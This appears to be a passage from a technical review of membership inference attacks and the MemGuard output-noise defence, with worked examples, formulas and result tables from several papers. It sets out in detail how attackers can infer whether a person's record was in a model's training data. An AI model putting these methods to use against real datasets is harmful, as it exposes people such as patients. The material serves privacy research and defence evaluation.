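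The pseudocode in the 2019 paper overwrites the saved noise with zeros at the start of each round, so a literal implementation would never add any noise. *SIGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prints a version that saves the noise after each successful round, which matches the original description. If the first round fails, no noise has been saved and the user receives the true confidence vector, so some records may get no protection.

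MemGuard repeats this process for every query. According to Wang and colleagues, the released code allows six rounds of up to 300 steps each, or up to 1,800 steps for one prediction. *NeuGuard* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists this heavy computation among MemGuard's drawbacks.

The number of steps MemGuard takes to find its noise can leak membership. Wang and colleagues counted the steps for each record and found different patterns for members and non-members. On Texas100, no member took more than 160 steps. An attacker could estimate the count from the service's response time, although network delays would make the estimate less precise. Wang and colleagues wanted to run MemGuard on encrypted predictions, where a dishonest server working with the attacker could count the steps exactly, so their version takes the same number of steps for every record. With larger steps, three rounds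 of ten or 19 steps gave protection comparable to the original setting.

### Phase II: how often to add it

MemGuard adds $r$ with probability $p$ and returns the true vector otherwise. If $r$ brings the defence classifier's score to exactly 0.5, the average score is

$$p \times 0.5 + (1-p) \times g(s)$$

This gets closer to 0.5 as $p$ grows, so the defender wants the largest $p$ that the budget allows. The average distortion is $p$ times the distortion of $r$, which gives

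$$p = \min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\lVert r\rVert_1},\ 1\right)$$

If $r$ fails to bring the score any closer to 0.5, $p$ is zero.

In the example, the distortion of $r$ is 0.8. With a budget of 0.5, MemGuard adds the noise with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The defence classifier's average score falls from 0.9 to 0.625 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.65. A budget of 0.8 or more would let MemGuard add the noise every time and bring the score to 0.5.

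The budget limits only the average distortion. The patient's doctor receives either the true vector or one with a distortion of 0.8, above the budget of 0.5, and cannot tell which. The prediction is pneumonia in both cases, but a doctor might order another test at 50% confidence and not at 90%.

### Why the same record always gets the same answer

If MemGuard made a new random choice for every query, an attacker could undo the noise by repeating the query. Suppose the attacker submits the pneumonia record 1,000 times and receives (0.50, 0.27, 0.23) about 625 times and (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) about 375 times. The distance between the two vectors is 0.8, and the attacker knows the budget, so they can use the formula to calculate $p$ = 0.625. The vector returned about 62.5% of the time must therefore be the noisy one, and the other is the true one.

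MemGuard therefore makes the random choice once per record. It rounds each feature of the submitted record and computes a hash, a number that depends on the whole record in a fixed but random-looking way. The hash is the seed for a pseudorandom number $p'$ between 0 and 1, and MemGuard adds the noise if $p'$ is smaller than $p$. The same record therefore always gets the same answer. Rounding is meant to stop the attacker from getting a new random choice by slightly altering the record.

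An attacker who knows the hash function can compute $p'$ but not $p$, because $p$ depends on the distance between the two vectors and the attacker sees only one of them. Jia and colleagues conclude that the attacker can't tell whether that vector is the true one.

This argument has gaps. Distortion cannot exceed 2, so with a budget of 0.5 the probability $p$ of adding noise is at least 0.25 for every record MemGuard can protect. If $p'$ is 0.1, the attacker therefore knows the vector is noisy, unless the search found no useful noise. Rounding does not change yes-or-no features, the only kind in Location and Texas100. An attacker could flip one of Texas100's 6,170 features, which would usually change the true vector very little but would produce a new hash and so a new random choice. Jia and colleagues did not test this attack.

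### Six attacks on three datasets

Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on Location, Texas100 and CH-MNIST, a collection of 5,000 images showing eight tissue types from colorectal cancer patients. They drew four separate sets from each dataset, with 10,000 records per set for Texas100 and 1,000 for the others. They trained the target network on one set and gave another to the attacker for a shadow model. They gave a third to the defender as non-members and used the last as non-members when scoring the attacks. All three target networks were heavily overfitted.

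The weakest of the six attacks was random guessing, included as a baseline. The other five were:

- **Neural network.** This is a shadow-model attack with one shadow model and a neural network trained on sorted confidence vectors.
- **Random forest.** This is the same attack with a random forest in place of the neural network.
- **Network with labels.** This attack, from Nasr and colleagues, leaves the vector unsorted and also uses a label. The attacker already knows 30% of the target's members and 30% of the non-members, and trains on those.
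- **Adversarial training.** The attacker runs Phase I on the shadow model's vectors and trains the neural network on both the true and the noisy versions. At the time, researchers considered this the most effective way to make a classifier resist adversarial examples.
- **Rounding.** The attacker rounds every score to one decimal place, in the hope of removing small noise, before training and using the neural network.

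Jia and colleagues called the last two attacks adaptive because they designed them with MemGuard in mind. The table gives accuracies without the defence, in percent. The last row comes from the formula for the misclassification attack, which Jia and colleagues did not run. That attack guesses "member" whenever the model predicts the correct label.

| | Location | Texas100 | CH-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
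| Target model: training accuracy | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| Target model: test accuracy | 60.3 | 51.6 | 72.0 |
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Neural network | 73.0 | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| Random forest | 73.7 | 67.3 | 58.7 |
| Network with labels | 81.1 | 74.0 | 58.4 |
| Adversarial training | 64.6 | 68.3 | 63.3 |
| Rounding | 72.9 | 69.2 | 63.0 |
| Misclassification attack, by the formula | 69.8 | 74.2 | 63.5 |

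The network with labels did best on Location and Texas100. Knowing some of the real members must have helped. Xu and colleagues also point to its access to unsorted scores and the label, which lets it learn a separate rule for each class. Sorting discards which class each score belongs to, so an attack on sorted scores has to apply one rule to every class.

With MemGuard, every attack became less accurate as the budget grew, on all three datasets. On Location, all of them fell to the level of random guessing at an average distortion of about 0.8. On CH-MNIST, the network with labels got there at about 0.3 and the others at about 0.7. Jia and colleagues plotted these results as curves, but Jia, in *MemGuard*, the code released with the paper, lists figures for the neural-network attack on Location:

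| Distortion budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack accuracy (%) | 73 | 69 | 62 | 55 | 52 | 50 |

Strong protection requires large changes to the probabilities that users receive. Distortion is twice the probability moved, so a budget of 0.7 allows MemGuard to move an average of 35 percentage points of probability between labels per answer, and a budget of 1.0 allows 50. A budget of 0.1 limits the average to 5 points, but it lowered the attack's accuracy by only 4 points.

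Jia and colleagues also checked whether the vectors of members and non-members still looked different. They measured normalised entropy, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and 1 when every label has the same:

$$-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_j s_j \log s_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of classes. The noise in the pneumonia example raises the entropy from 0.35 to 0.94. Members tend to have low entropy because the model is confident about them. For each dataset, the researchers plotted how often each entropy value occurred among members and non-members, and measured the largest gap between the two curves. With a budget of 1, the gap shrank from 0.27 to 0.11 on Location, from 0.41 to 0.05 on Texas100 and from 0.30 to 0.06 on CH-MNIST.

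Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, but ignores whether the predicted label is correct. The misclassification attack uses only whether the label is correct, and MemGuard never changes the label, so the attack's accuracy stays at about 70%, 74% and 64% whatever the budget. On Texas100 and CH-MNIST, this is higher than the accuracy of any attack that Jia and colleagues ran, even against undefended models. Their finding that MemGuard reduces attacks to random guessing therefore holds only for the attacks they tested, and researchers re-tested the defence with stronger ones in 2020.

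### Noise that transfers between classifiers

The defender computes the noise against $g$, but the attacker uses a different classifier, trained on different data, so MemGuard depends on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one classifier to mislead others trained for the same task. The noise probably transfers because all membership classifiers learn roughly the same thing, that very confident vectors belong to members. Making a vector less confident should therefore affect all of them.

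In one test on the Location dataset, the attack's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers gave the defence classifier two, three or four hidden layers and kept the attacker's network the same. The noise also misled the random forest, which works quite differently from a neural network.

The comparison of defence classifiers covered only one dataset and one attack. Every attack except random guessing used a classifier that learned from confidence vectors how members differ from non-members. Noise that transfers between such classifiers may not mislead an attack based on other information.

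The attack classifier adversarially trained to resist the noise was weak even without any defence. It scored 64.6% on the Location dataset, 8 points below the ordinary neural network. Jia and colleagues note that nobody knew how to build classifiers that reliably resist adversarial examples, and regard this as an advantage for the defender. This is a fair point about attackers who need such a classifier, but it doesn't apply to those who use simple rules, such as checking whether the prediction is correct, because they have no classifier to mislead.

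### Comparison with other defences

Jia and colleagues compared MemGuard with L2 regularisation, adversarial regularisation, dropout, model stacking and DP-SGD. For each defence, they measured the accuracy of the neural-network attack and the average distortion, which is the average distance between the defended model's confidence vectors and the original model's. They tested each defence at several strengths, except model stacking, which has no setting that easily controls the trade-off between the two. At any given distortion, the attack was least accurate against MemGuard.

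The MemGuard paper also tests a version that skips the search in Phase I. It draws random probabilities that add up to 1 and gives the largest to the predicted label. This preserves the label but ignores the true confidence vector, and it offered less protection than the full method for the same distortion.

The researchers measured label loss too, which is the share of records whose predicted label the defence changes. For MemGuard it is always zero. The training-time defences had to change many labels before they reduced the attack's accuracy substantially. Model stacking had the largest reported effect:

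| Model stacking | Attack accuracy (%) | Average distortion | Label loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 50.0 | 1.63 | 56.3 |
| Texas100 | 50.8 | 1.28 | 37.9 |
| CH-MNIST | 50.0 | 0.81 | 18.3 |

Both measures favour MemGuard because they use the original model's answers as the standard. The original Texas100 model mislabels 48% of new records. If a retrained model corrected some of those mistakes, each correction would count as label loss and add to the distortion. Moderate L2 regularisation made models more accurate in experiments by Shokri and colleagues, but this comparison would have counted that improvement as damage. Test accuracy would have been a fairer measure of how each defence affects the user.

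The comparison also put DP-SGD at a disadvantage by using very little noise. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient to a fixed maximum size, then adds random noise whose standard deviation is that maximum times a setting called the noise multiplier. Jia and colleagues tried multipliers from 0 to 0.2, so the standard deviation was at most a fifth of the largest contribution one record could make. Noise this small can disrupt an attack in practice, but the mathematical limit it puts on leakage is extremely weak, so the results show how DP-SGD performs with almost none of the protection it was designed to give.

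Jia and Gong's more general objection to differential privacy is that it protects against every possible attacker, which they consider more than a defence against inference attacks needs, and that the extra protection reduces accuracy. The objection is reasonable if the defender knows roughly what the attacker will do, but a defender who doesn't know needs protection against every attacker.

### What Jia and colleagues guarantee and what they measure

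MemGuard's formal guarantees concern usefulness. The predicted label stays the same for every query, the output is always a valid list of probabilities, and the average distortion stays within the budget. These guarantees follow from the algorithm, so they hold for any dataset and any attacker. Other useful properties can still change, for example the order of the labels below the top one, or how often predictions made with 90% confidence are correct.

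Jia and colleagues give no comparable proof about privacy that would limit how accurate an attack on a protected model can be. To choose the budget, they suggest running several attacks at different budgets and taking the smallest budget that keeps every attack below an acceptable accuracy. This protects the owner against the attacks tested but doesn't show whether the defence works against others.

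A defender could instead prepare for the best possible attack by an opponent who knows the defence. Jia and Gong describe game-theoretic methods for this but reject them because the computing time grows exponentially with the number of values the defender may alter. MemGuard avoids this exponential computing time by designing its noise against one stand-in attacker and relying on that noise to fool other attackers too.

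Jia and colleagues say they consider only black-box attackers and leave white-box attacks to future work. One use they suggest is a classifier inside an app on the customer's device, but a customer who extracts the model from the app can compute the true confidence vector and bypass MemGuard. Jia and colleagues also assume that the target is a neural network with a softmax output, because the search for noise works on its logits.

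Later papers describe other ways for black-box attackers to avoid the noise. *TIER* (2026) calls inference-time defences such as MemGuard "ineffective" against attacks that exploit maps of the features behind a prediction. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar point about an attack that estimates a language model's probabilities from the meaning of the words it predicts, since MemGuard does not change those words. MemGuard is still a standard comparison for defences that need no retraining. *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Liao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the main baseline for a defence that adds random noise to the outputs of models that look for security flaws in code.

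## MemGuard re-tested by attackers who know it, 2020

MemGuard never changes a predicted label, so the misclassification attack is as accurate with the defence as without it. The table compares this attack's accuracy, calculated from the figures Jia and colleagues published for their models, with the results they reported for their own attacks. All values are percentages.

| | Location | Texas100 | CH-MNIST |
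|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack by Jia and colleagues, no defence | 81.1 | 74.0 | 63.3 |
| Their attacks against MemGuard with a large noise budget | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Misclassification attack, with or without MemGuard | 69.8 | 74.2 | 63.5 |

The last row shows the lowest accuracy to which MemGuard can reduce the best attack, whatever its noise budget. On Location, MemGuard could at most reduce that accuracy from 81.1% to 69.8%. On the other two datasets, no attack by Jia and colleagues had exceeded this minimum even without the defence, so MemGuard had nothing to remove. Results near 50% are a sign that the attacks were weak.

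In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recommend routinely comparing attacks on the confidence scores with the misclassification attack. If the score-based attacks do much worse, the defence has obscured the scores without removing the leak, an effect they call confidence masking.

A masking defence can only remove what the confidence scores reveal beyond the predicted labels, and that amount varies between models. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) found that confidence-based attacks on single models barely beat the misclassification attack. But in their 2020 paper re-testing MemGuard, Song and Mittal attacked a CIFAR-100 network on which the misclassification attack reached 58.5% and a simple confidence attack reached 73.7%. Disguising the scores of a model like that could in principle lower the confidence attack's result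 by about 15 percentage points.

### Attacks with no classifier to mislead

Song and Mittal used attacks that have no classifier for MemGuard to mislead. They suspected that tests using neural-network attacks had underestimated leaks, because the results depend on settings such as the number of layers and the learning rate. Three of their attacks compute a single score for each record and compare it with a threshold learned from a shadow model. The scores are the probability the model gives to the correct label, the entropy of the confidence vector, and a new measure called modified entropy, which also takes the correct label into account. A fourth attack, based on misclassification, needs no threshold.

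Earlier threshold attacks used the same threshold for every class. Suppose a shadow model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.97 for pneumonia patients in its training set and 0.75 for other pneumonia patients, but 0.80 and 0.55 for asthma patients. A single threshold of 0.86 works for pneumonia but would label every asthma patient a non-member. For each class, Song and Mittal choose the threshold that best separates the shadow model's members from its non-members. On an undefended Texas100 model, this raised the accuracy of the confidence attack from 64.7% to 67.8%.

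Entropy has a more basic flaw as a membership score. A model that is certain and right has an entropy of zero, and so does a model that is certain and wrong. Members mostly belong to the first group, while a confident mistake is strong evidence of a non-member. Modified entropy takes the correct label $y$ into account:

$$\text{Mentr}(F(x), y) = -(1 - F(x)_y)\log F(x)_y - \sum_{i \neq y} F(x)_i \log(1 - F(x)_i)$$

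$F(x)_i$ is the probability the model gives to label $i$. The score falls as the probability of the correct label rises, and increases with the probability of any wrong label. It is 0 when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and infinite when it gives a wrong label a probability of 1.

For the patient whose vector was 0.90 for pneumonia, 0.07 for bronchitis and 0.03 for asthma, the ordinary entropy is 0.39 whichever disease the patient has. The modified entropy is 0.02 if the patient has pneumonia and 5.48 if the patient has asthma. MemGuard's noise changed the vector to 0.50, 0.27 and 0.23, which gives a modified entropy of 0.49 with pneumonia and 1.56 with asthma. The noise shrinks the difference, but a wrong prediction still gets the higher score.

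### Learning the thresholds from a defended shadow model

Song and Mittal also let the attacker adapt to the defence. Their attacker knows the defence, trains a shadow model, applies the same defence to it and learns the thresholds from the defended outputs.

For the patient above, a threshold of 0.86 learned from an undefended shadow model would fail, because MemGuard lowers the confidence of many members to around 0.50 and the attacker would label them all non-members. An attacker who applies MemGuard to the shadow model sees that members now get about 0.50 and can lower the threshold to, say, 0.35. At that threshold, the attack mostly separates patients the model diagnosed correctly from those it got wrong, a distinction MemGuard does not change.

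Song and Mittal trained new target models on Location and Texas100, following the original setup. The table gives attack accuracies in percent, with Jia and colleagues' earlier best result in the first row.

| Attack | Location, no defence | Location, MemGuard | Texas100, no defence | Texas100, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best attack by Jia and colleagues | 81.1 | 50.1 | 74.0 | 50.3 |
| Misclassification | 68.7 | 68.7 | 74.2 | 74.2 |
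| Confidence in the correct label | 76.3 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 74.1 |
| Entropy | 61.6 | 52.1 | 66.6 | 54.6 |
| Modified entropy | 78.1 | 68.8 | 79.4 | 74.0 |

The best attacks on the protected models reached 69.1% and 74.2% accuracy. With MemGuard in place, the confidence and modified-entropy attacks came within half a percentage point, on both datasets, of the floor set by the misclassification attack, which uses only whether the predicted label is correct. So on these models, MemGuard hid nearly everything the scores revealed beyond the correctness of the label, at least from these attacks.

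### Why the original adaptive attacks were too weak

Jia and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows about MemGuard, and they intended two of their six attacks to adapt to it. Song and Mittal point out that the other four did not take the defence into account. Choquette-Choo and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that the attack classifiers had learned from undefended shadow models that high confidence indicates membership, while MemGuard removes high confidence.

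One of the adaptive attacks rounded every score to one decimal place, which helps only if the noise is small. The noisy vector in the example rounds to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which does not reveal the original 0.9. The other attack used adversarial training, in which the attacker trains a classifier on noisy vectors as well as true ones. Song and Mittal object that classifiers trained this way generalise poorly, so new noise still misleads them.

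The adversarially trained attacker ran MemGuard's own search for noise on the shadow model's vectors, so their statement that the attacker in these tests did not know the exact algorithm that produces the noise isn't quite right. A better explanation is that this attacker's classifier received sorted scores without the record's correct label, so the attacker could not tell whether a prediction was right, however much they knew about the noise. The only attack that used labels, the network with labels, was among the four that did not account for the defence.

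The adversarially trained attack was also a poor test because, on Location, it was 8 points less accurate than the ordinary network even without the defence. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) uses a better test. It protects records with near-duplicate images called shields, and tests them against an attacker whose shadow models also include shields. On undefended records, this attacker identified 24% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, compared with 17% for the standard version. Against the shields, it did essentially no better than chance, even when it queried the shields themselves. The paper doesn't claim that shields will withstand future attacks, but its result is much stronger evidence than one from an attack that hadn't been checked on undefended records.

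Defences often look weaker once attacks are adapted to them. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studied leaks from tokenizers, which split text into pieces for a language model. It measured attacks by AUC, the probability that a random member of the training data gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. Removing the most revealing tokens cut the AUC of an unadapted attack to 0.548, but an adapted attack reached 0.694.

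### What MemGuard still does

It is fair to say in MemGuard's defence that the misclassification attack falls outside the threat it was designed for. Jia and colleagues define the attacker as someone whose classifier takes a confidence vector and labels the record "member" or "non-member", but the misclassification attack also needs the record's correct label. Attackers don't always have it. In Texas100 the label is the patient's main procedure, and someone who knows a patient's diagnoses may not know which operation followed. Of Song and Mittal's attacks, the entropy attack comes closest to using the vector alone, although it still uses the correct label to pick a threshold. MemGuard reduced its accuracy to 52.1% and 54.6%.

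I find this argument only partly convincing. One of the attacks Jia and colleagues chose to test used labels, so they evidently thought such attackers mattered. Their paper is also about black-box membership inference in general, and the person most likely to have a training record, such as an insurer or a former employee, may well have all of it, including the label.

MemGuard lowers the accuracy of the best attack by 12 points on Location and 5 on Texas100. The drop on Location, from 81.1% to 69.1%, compares two different attackers, because the 81.1% came from a network that already knew 30% of the members. Among Song and Mittal's own attacks, the drop on Location is 9 points, from 78.1% to 69.1%. MemGuard leaves test accuracy unchanged, which no defence that retrains the model can guarantee.

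*Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture* reports an independent re-test from 2021, in which the attacker knew half of the training set. The table gives the accuracy of the best attack that queries each record once. The last column comes from the misclassification formula. All values are percentages.

| Dataset | No defence | MemGuard | Floor |
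|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100 | 67.3 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| Texas100 | 66.0 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8 | 68.7 | 61.5 |

On the shopping and hospital data, MemGuard again reduced the attack to about the floor. On CIFAR-100, where the scores revealed much more than the labels, MemGuard removed less than half of the difference. Attacks that use only labels but query altered copies of each record did better against MemGuard on all three datasets. With those attacks included, MemGuard's total reduction was between 1.3 and 4.9 points.

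### Which people remain exposed

Average accuracy doesn't show how confident the attacker can be about any one person. For this, Song and Mittal defined a privacy risk score, the probability that a record is a member given the model's output for it. If members and non-members are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

$$r(z) = \frac{P(F(x) \mid z \in D_{\text{train}})}{P(F(x) \mid z \in D_{\text{train}}) + P(F(x) \mid z \in D_{\text{test}})}$$

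where $z$ is the record. The attacker estimates both probabilities from a shadow model, using the modified entropy of records in the same class. If a certain range of modified entropy contains 30% of the shadow model's members in that class and 10% of its non-members, a record in that range has a risk score of 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The scores were fairly well calibrated. When Song and Mittal grouped records by score, the real share of members in each group was typically within 0.05 to 0.09 of the score on the Purchase100 models. The outputs of a neural-network attack were off by about 0.26.

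The attacker can then accuse only people whose score passes a strict threshold. The table gives the results on Texas100, in percent.

| Minimum risk score | No defence: precision | No defence: members found | MemGuard: precision | MemGuard: members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 88.2 | 1.4 |
| 0.8 | 81.2 | 45.3 | 82.6 | 18.7 |
| 0.6 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 71.3 | 70.5 |
| 0.5 | 70.6 | 94.3 | 66.0 | 99.9 |

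This is the best evidence in MemGuard's favour. At the strictest threshold, the share of members found falls from 21.2% to 1.4%, or from about 2,120 of the 10,000 patients to about 140. The last row is roughly what the misclassification attack achieves alone, since it flags nearly every member along with the half of non-members that the model labels correctly. The floor consists largely of correct guesses about non-members, because a record that the model gets wrong is almost certainly not from a training set it fitted perfectly. For someone worried about exposure as a patient, being correctly ruled out is much less harmful than being confidently identified. Still, 140 patients identified with 88% precision is a serious leak for a hospital.

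The risk also varied by class, so a patient's exposure depended partly on which procedure they had. On the undefended Texas100 model, the average score ranged from about 0.50 for the safest procedures to 0.90 for the most exposed. Each class's average score had a correlation of 0.94 with its generalisation gap.

### Adversarial regularisation and early stopping

Against adversarial regularisation, the same attacks were about 8 points more accurate than the attacks Nasr and colleagues had reported. The defence does give some protection, but it also lowers test accuracy, so Song and Mittal asked whether a simpler method could give the same protection for the same loss of accuracy.

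Song and Mittal's alternative was early stopping. Models memorise more as they make more passes over the training data, so the owner can save a copy after each pass and release an early one. They picked the copy whose test accuracy was closest to the defended model's. The results are in percent.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase100, no defence | 99.8 | 80.9 | 67.1 |
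| Purchase100, adversarial regularisation | 92.7 | 76.6 | 59.5 |
| Purchase100, early stopping | 92.9 | 76.4 | 59.2 |
| Texas100, no defence | 81.0 | 52.3 | 67.8 |
| Texas100, adversarial regularisation | 56.6 | 46.4 | 58.6 |
| Texas100, early stopping | 59.3 | 47.9 | 59.5 |

Adversarial regularisation and early stopping are practically tied, but early stopping needs no reference data or second network. For a few people, adversarial regularisation was worse than no defence. On the undefended Purchase100 model, no training-set member had a risk score of 0.8 or more, but on the defended model an attacker could identify 0.2% of members, around 40 shoppers, with 83% precision. The group is small and I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figure, but an average attack accuracy would have hidden it.

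Early stopping is a benchmark here, but not a particularly strong defence. *On the Effectiveness of Regularization Against Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that stopping earlier consistently weakened the attacks and reduced accuracy, though other methods were more effective. The protection also depends on when training stops. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025), the early-stopped network had the same 99.97% training accuracy as the original, and privacy barely improved. Owners usually stop when test accuracy peaks, which may be long after the model has fitted its training records.

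SELENA, the defence proposed in *Mitigating Membership Inference Attacks by Self-Distillation Through a Novel Ensemble Architecture*, held attacks on Texas100 to 55.1%. Early stopping, the benchmark, gave the same protection only at a test accuracy 13.4 points lower than SELENA's.

### Does the attacker need the parameters?

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr had argued in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) that black-box attacks miss much of the leak. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters until the gradient of the loss on the training records is close to zero. An attacker who has the parameters can compute the gradient for any record, and a small gradient suggests that the record was in the training set. The three researchers trained a neural network on these gradients, the outputs of each layer, the loss and the label, for an attacker who already knew half of the training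 set. Layer outputs alone barely improved on the black-box attack, but gradients improved on it by as much as 6.6 points.

Song and Mittal compared these results with their own threshold attacks, which see only the confidence vector. Accuracies are in percent.

| Target model | Black-box network, Nasr and colleagues | White-box network, Nasr and colleagues | Best threshold attack (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
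| Purchase100 | 67.6 | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| Texas100 | 63.0 | 68.3 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (DenseNet) | 67.7 | 74.3 | 73.7 |

On Texas100 and CIFAR-100, the white-box advantage shrank to about half a point. The parameters clearly helped only on Purchase100, where the white-box attack beat the best black-box attack by 5.8 points. Nasr and colleagues also reported 75.1% white-box attack accuracy on an AlexNet with 99% training and 44% test accuracy. The misclassification attack would have reached 77.5% on that model without using its scores or parameters.

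The small difference makes sense because the gradient for each logit depends only on the confidence vector and the correct label, so a black-box attacker can compute it too. On the AlexNet, gradients from the last layer alone gave an attack accuracy of 75.10%, and using the gradients and outputs of every layer raised it only to 75.18%.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, proved that the best possible attack depends only on the loss, which a black-box attacker can compute from the scores. Their proof assumes that the probability of training ending at particular parameters depends only on their training loss. Jebreel and colleagues still cite the result as a reason to study only black-box attacks, but Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, showed that this assumption does not hold for ordinary gradient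 descent, which takes steps of a fixed size on small batches. In their analysis the best attack also uses the record's gradient, adjusted for how sharply the loss curves in each direction, which requires the parameters. An attack built on this formula beat earlier ones in simple settings.

Their analysis assumes that the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl near the end of training, and that removing one record hardly changes the bowl's shape. Suri and colleagues expect the second assumption to hold unless the record is an outlier, but outliers are often the people most at risk. I think access to a finished model's parameters usually adds little to a good black-box attack, though nobody has proved that it can't add more.

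An attacker can learn more from a model's parameters by seeing them repeatedly during training. In federated learning, participants keep their own data and train a shared model by sending parameter updates to a server. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker control of the server. Using five snapshots of a participant's updates, the attack reached 85.1% accuracy on an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.1% against a single finished model. On Texas100 and Purchase100 it did slightly worse than against the finished model. When the server also tampered with the training, by isolating one participant from the others and raising the model's error on the target records, accuracy on the AlexNet reached 92.1%.

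An attacker who has the model's parameters can also bypass MemGuard's noise. The accuracy of the best threshold attacks would then go back up from 69.1% to 78.1% on Location and from 74.2% to 79.4% on Texas100.

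## Inferring membership from predicted labels alone, 2020 to 2021

Song and Mittal's attacks on MemGuard used one query per record and hardly beat the misclassification attack. An attacker can learn more from the labels by querying the model with many altered copies of a record. If the model still labels the copies correctly when they are far from the original, the record was probably in the training set. Choquette-Choo and colleagues based attacks on this idea in 2020. Li and Zhang worked on the same problem at about the same time, and their *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2021) describes attacks that need less information about the target.

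### Distance instead of confidence

The idea is easiest to follow in logistic regression with two classes. The model passes the sum $w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, through the function $\sigma$ to get the probability $h(x)$ of the positive class. The predicted label changes where the sum is zero, which is the decision boundary. The distance from a record to this boundary is

$$\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\lVert w \rVert_2} = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(h(x))}{\lVert w \rVert_2}$$

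Here $\sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of $\sigma$, and $\lVert w \rVert_2$ is the length of $w$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). That length is the same for every record, so ranking records by confidence or by distance gives the same order.

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from two test results, with $w$ = (3, 4) and $b$ = −10. For a patient with results (2, 2), $w \cdot x + b$ = 4, which gives a probability of 0.98 and a distance of 4/5 = 0.8 from the boundary. For a patient with results (2, 1.5), it is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88 and a distance of 0.4. A defence could hide the difference by returning 0.6 for both patients. But an attacker can still alter each patient's results gradually until the label changes, and the first patient's results need twice as large a change. Here, a threshold on that distance works exactly as well as a threshold on the hidden probability.

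For neural networks the relationship is only approximate. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expected it to hold because earlier research had found that networks behave almost linearly close to the data. When Li and Zhang measured it, the smallest change that altered the label averaged 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members on their most overfitted CIFAR-10 network. They also calculated a guaranteed minimum distance for each record, and its average was larger for members in 23 of 24 networks, though sometimes only slightly.

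### Measuring the distance with labels

The most precise method is a search called HopSkipJump, which other researchers had designed to make adversarial examples. The search starts from any input that the model labels differently from the record, such as random pixels, then repeatedly halves the gap between that input and the record to find a point on the boundary. It queries small variations around the point to estimate which way the boundary runs, moves along it towards the record, and repeats. The record's distance to the closest boundary point found is its membership score. Records that the model mislabels get a distance of zero, so this attack includes the misclassification attack.

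A method that needs fewer queries adds random noise to the record many times and counts how often the model still gives the correct label. Records far from the decision boundary keep their label more often. For yes-or-no features, the attacker instead flips each one with a small probability, chosen by attacking a shadow model.

For images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also tried the alterations used in data augmentation. The attacker queries the model with the original and either two copies rotated a few degrees in opposite directions or copies shifted by a pixel or two. A small classifier, trained on a shadow model, decides whether the image is a member from which of the predicted labels were correct. Rotations of 1 to 8 degrees and shifts of one or two pixels worked. Smaller changes rarely altered a label, and larger ones altered the labels of members and non-members alike.

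Li and Zhang's boundary attack doesn't need a shadow model. The attacker makes 100 images of random pixels, treats them as non-members and measures how far each is from the model's decision boundary. The attacker then uses a percentile of these distances as the threshold for membership. Any percentile from the 30th to the 80th gave similarly good results.

They also proposed a transfer attack, which works without querying the target about the candidate record. The attacker has records similar to the training data, asks the target to label them and trains a shadow model on those labels. The attacker then computes the candidate's loss on the shadow model and guesses "member" if it is low. The shadow model was not trained on any of the records being tested, but members and non-members still had different losses because it had copied much of the target's decision boundary. On the most overfitted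 CIFAR-10 network, the AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.815 for the misclassification attack. On CIFAR-100 and a set of face photographs, where the attacker had relatively less data, the transfer attack did no better than the misclassification attack.

### Results with and without MemGuard

Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared these attacks with an attack that uses the full confidence vector. For MemGuard, they allowed any change to the vector that kept the predicted label. The table gives attack accuracies in percent. The label-only attack combines boundary distance with shifted copies on the two image datasets (CIFAR-100 and MNIST) and uses random noise with 10,000 queries per record on the others.

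| Dataset | Misclassification attack | Confidence attack, no defence | Confidence attack, MemGuard | Label-only attack, with or without MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| MNIST | 53.2 | 55.7 | 50.0 | 58.7 |
| Purchase100 | 67.1 | 86.1 | 50.0 | 87.4 |
| Texas100 | 73.9 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 80.3 |
| Location | 72.1 | 92.6 | 50.0 | 89.2 |
| Adult | 58.7 | 59.9 | 50.0 | 58.7 |

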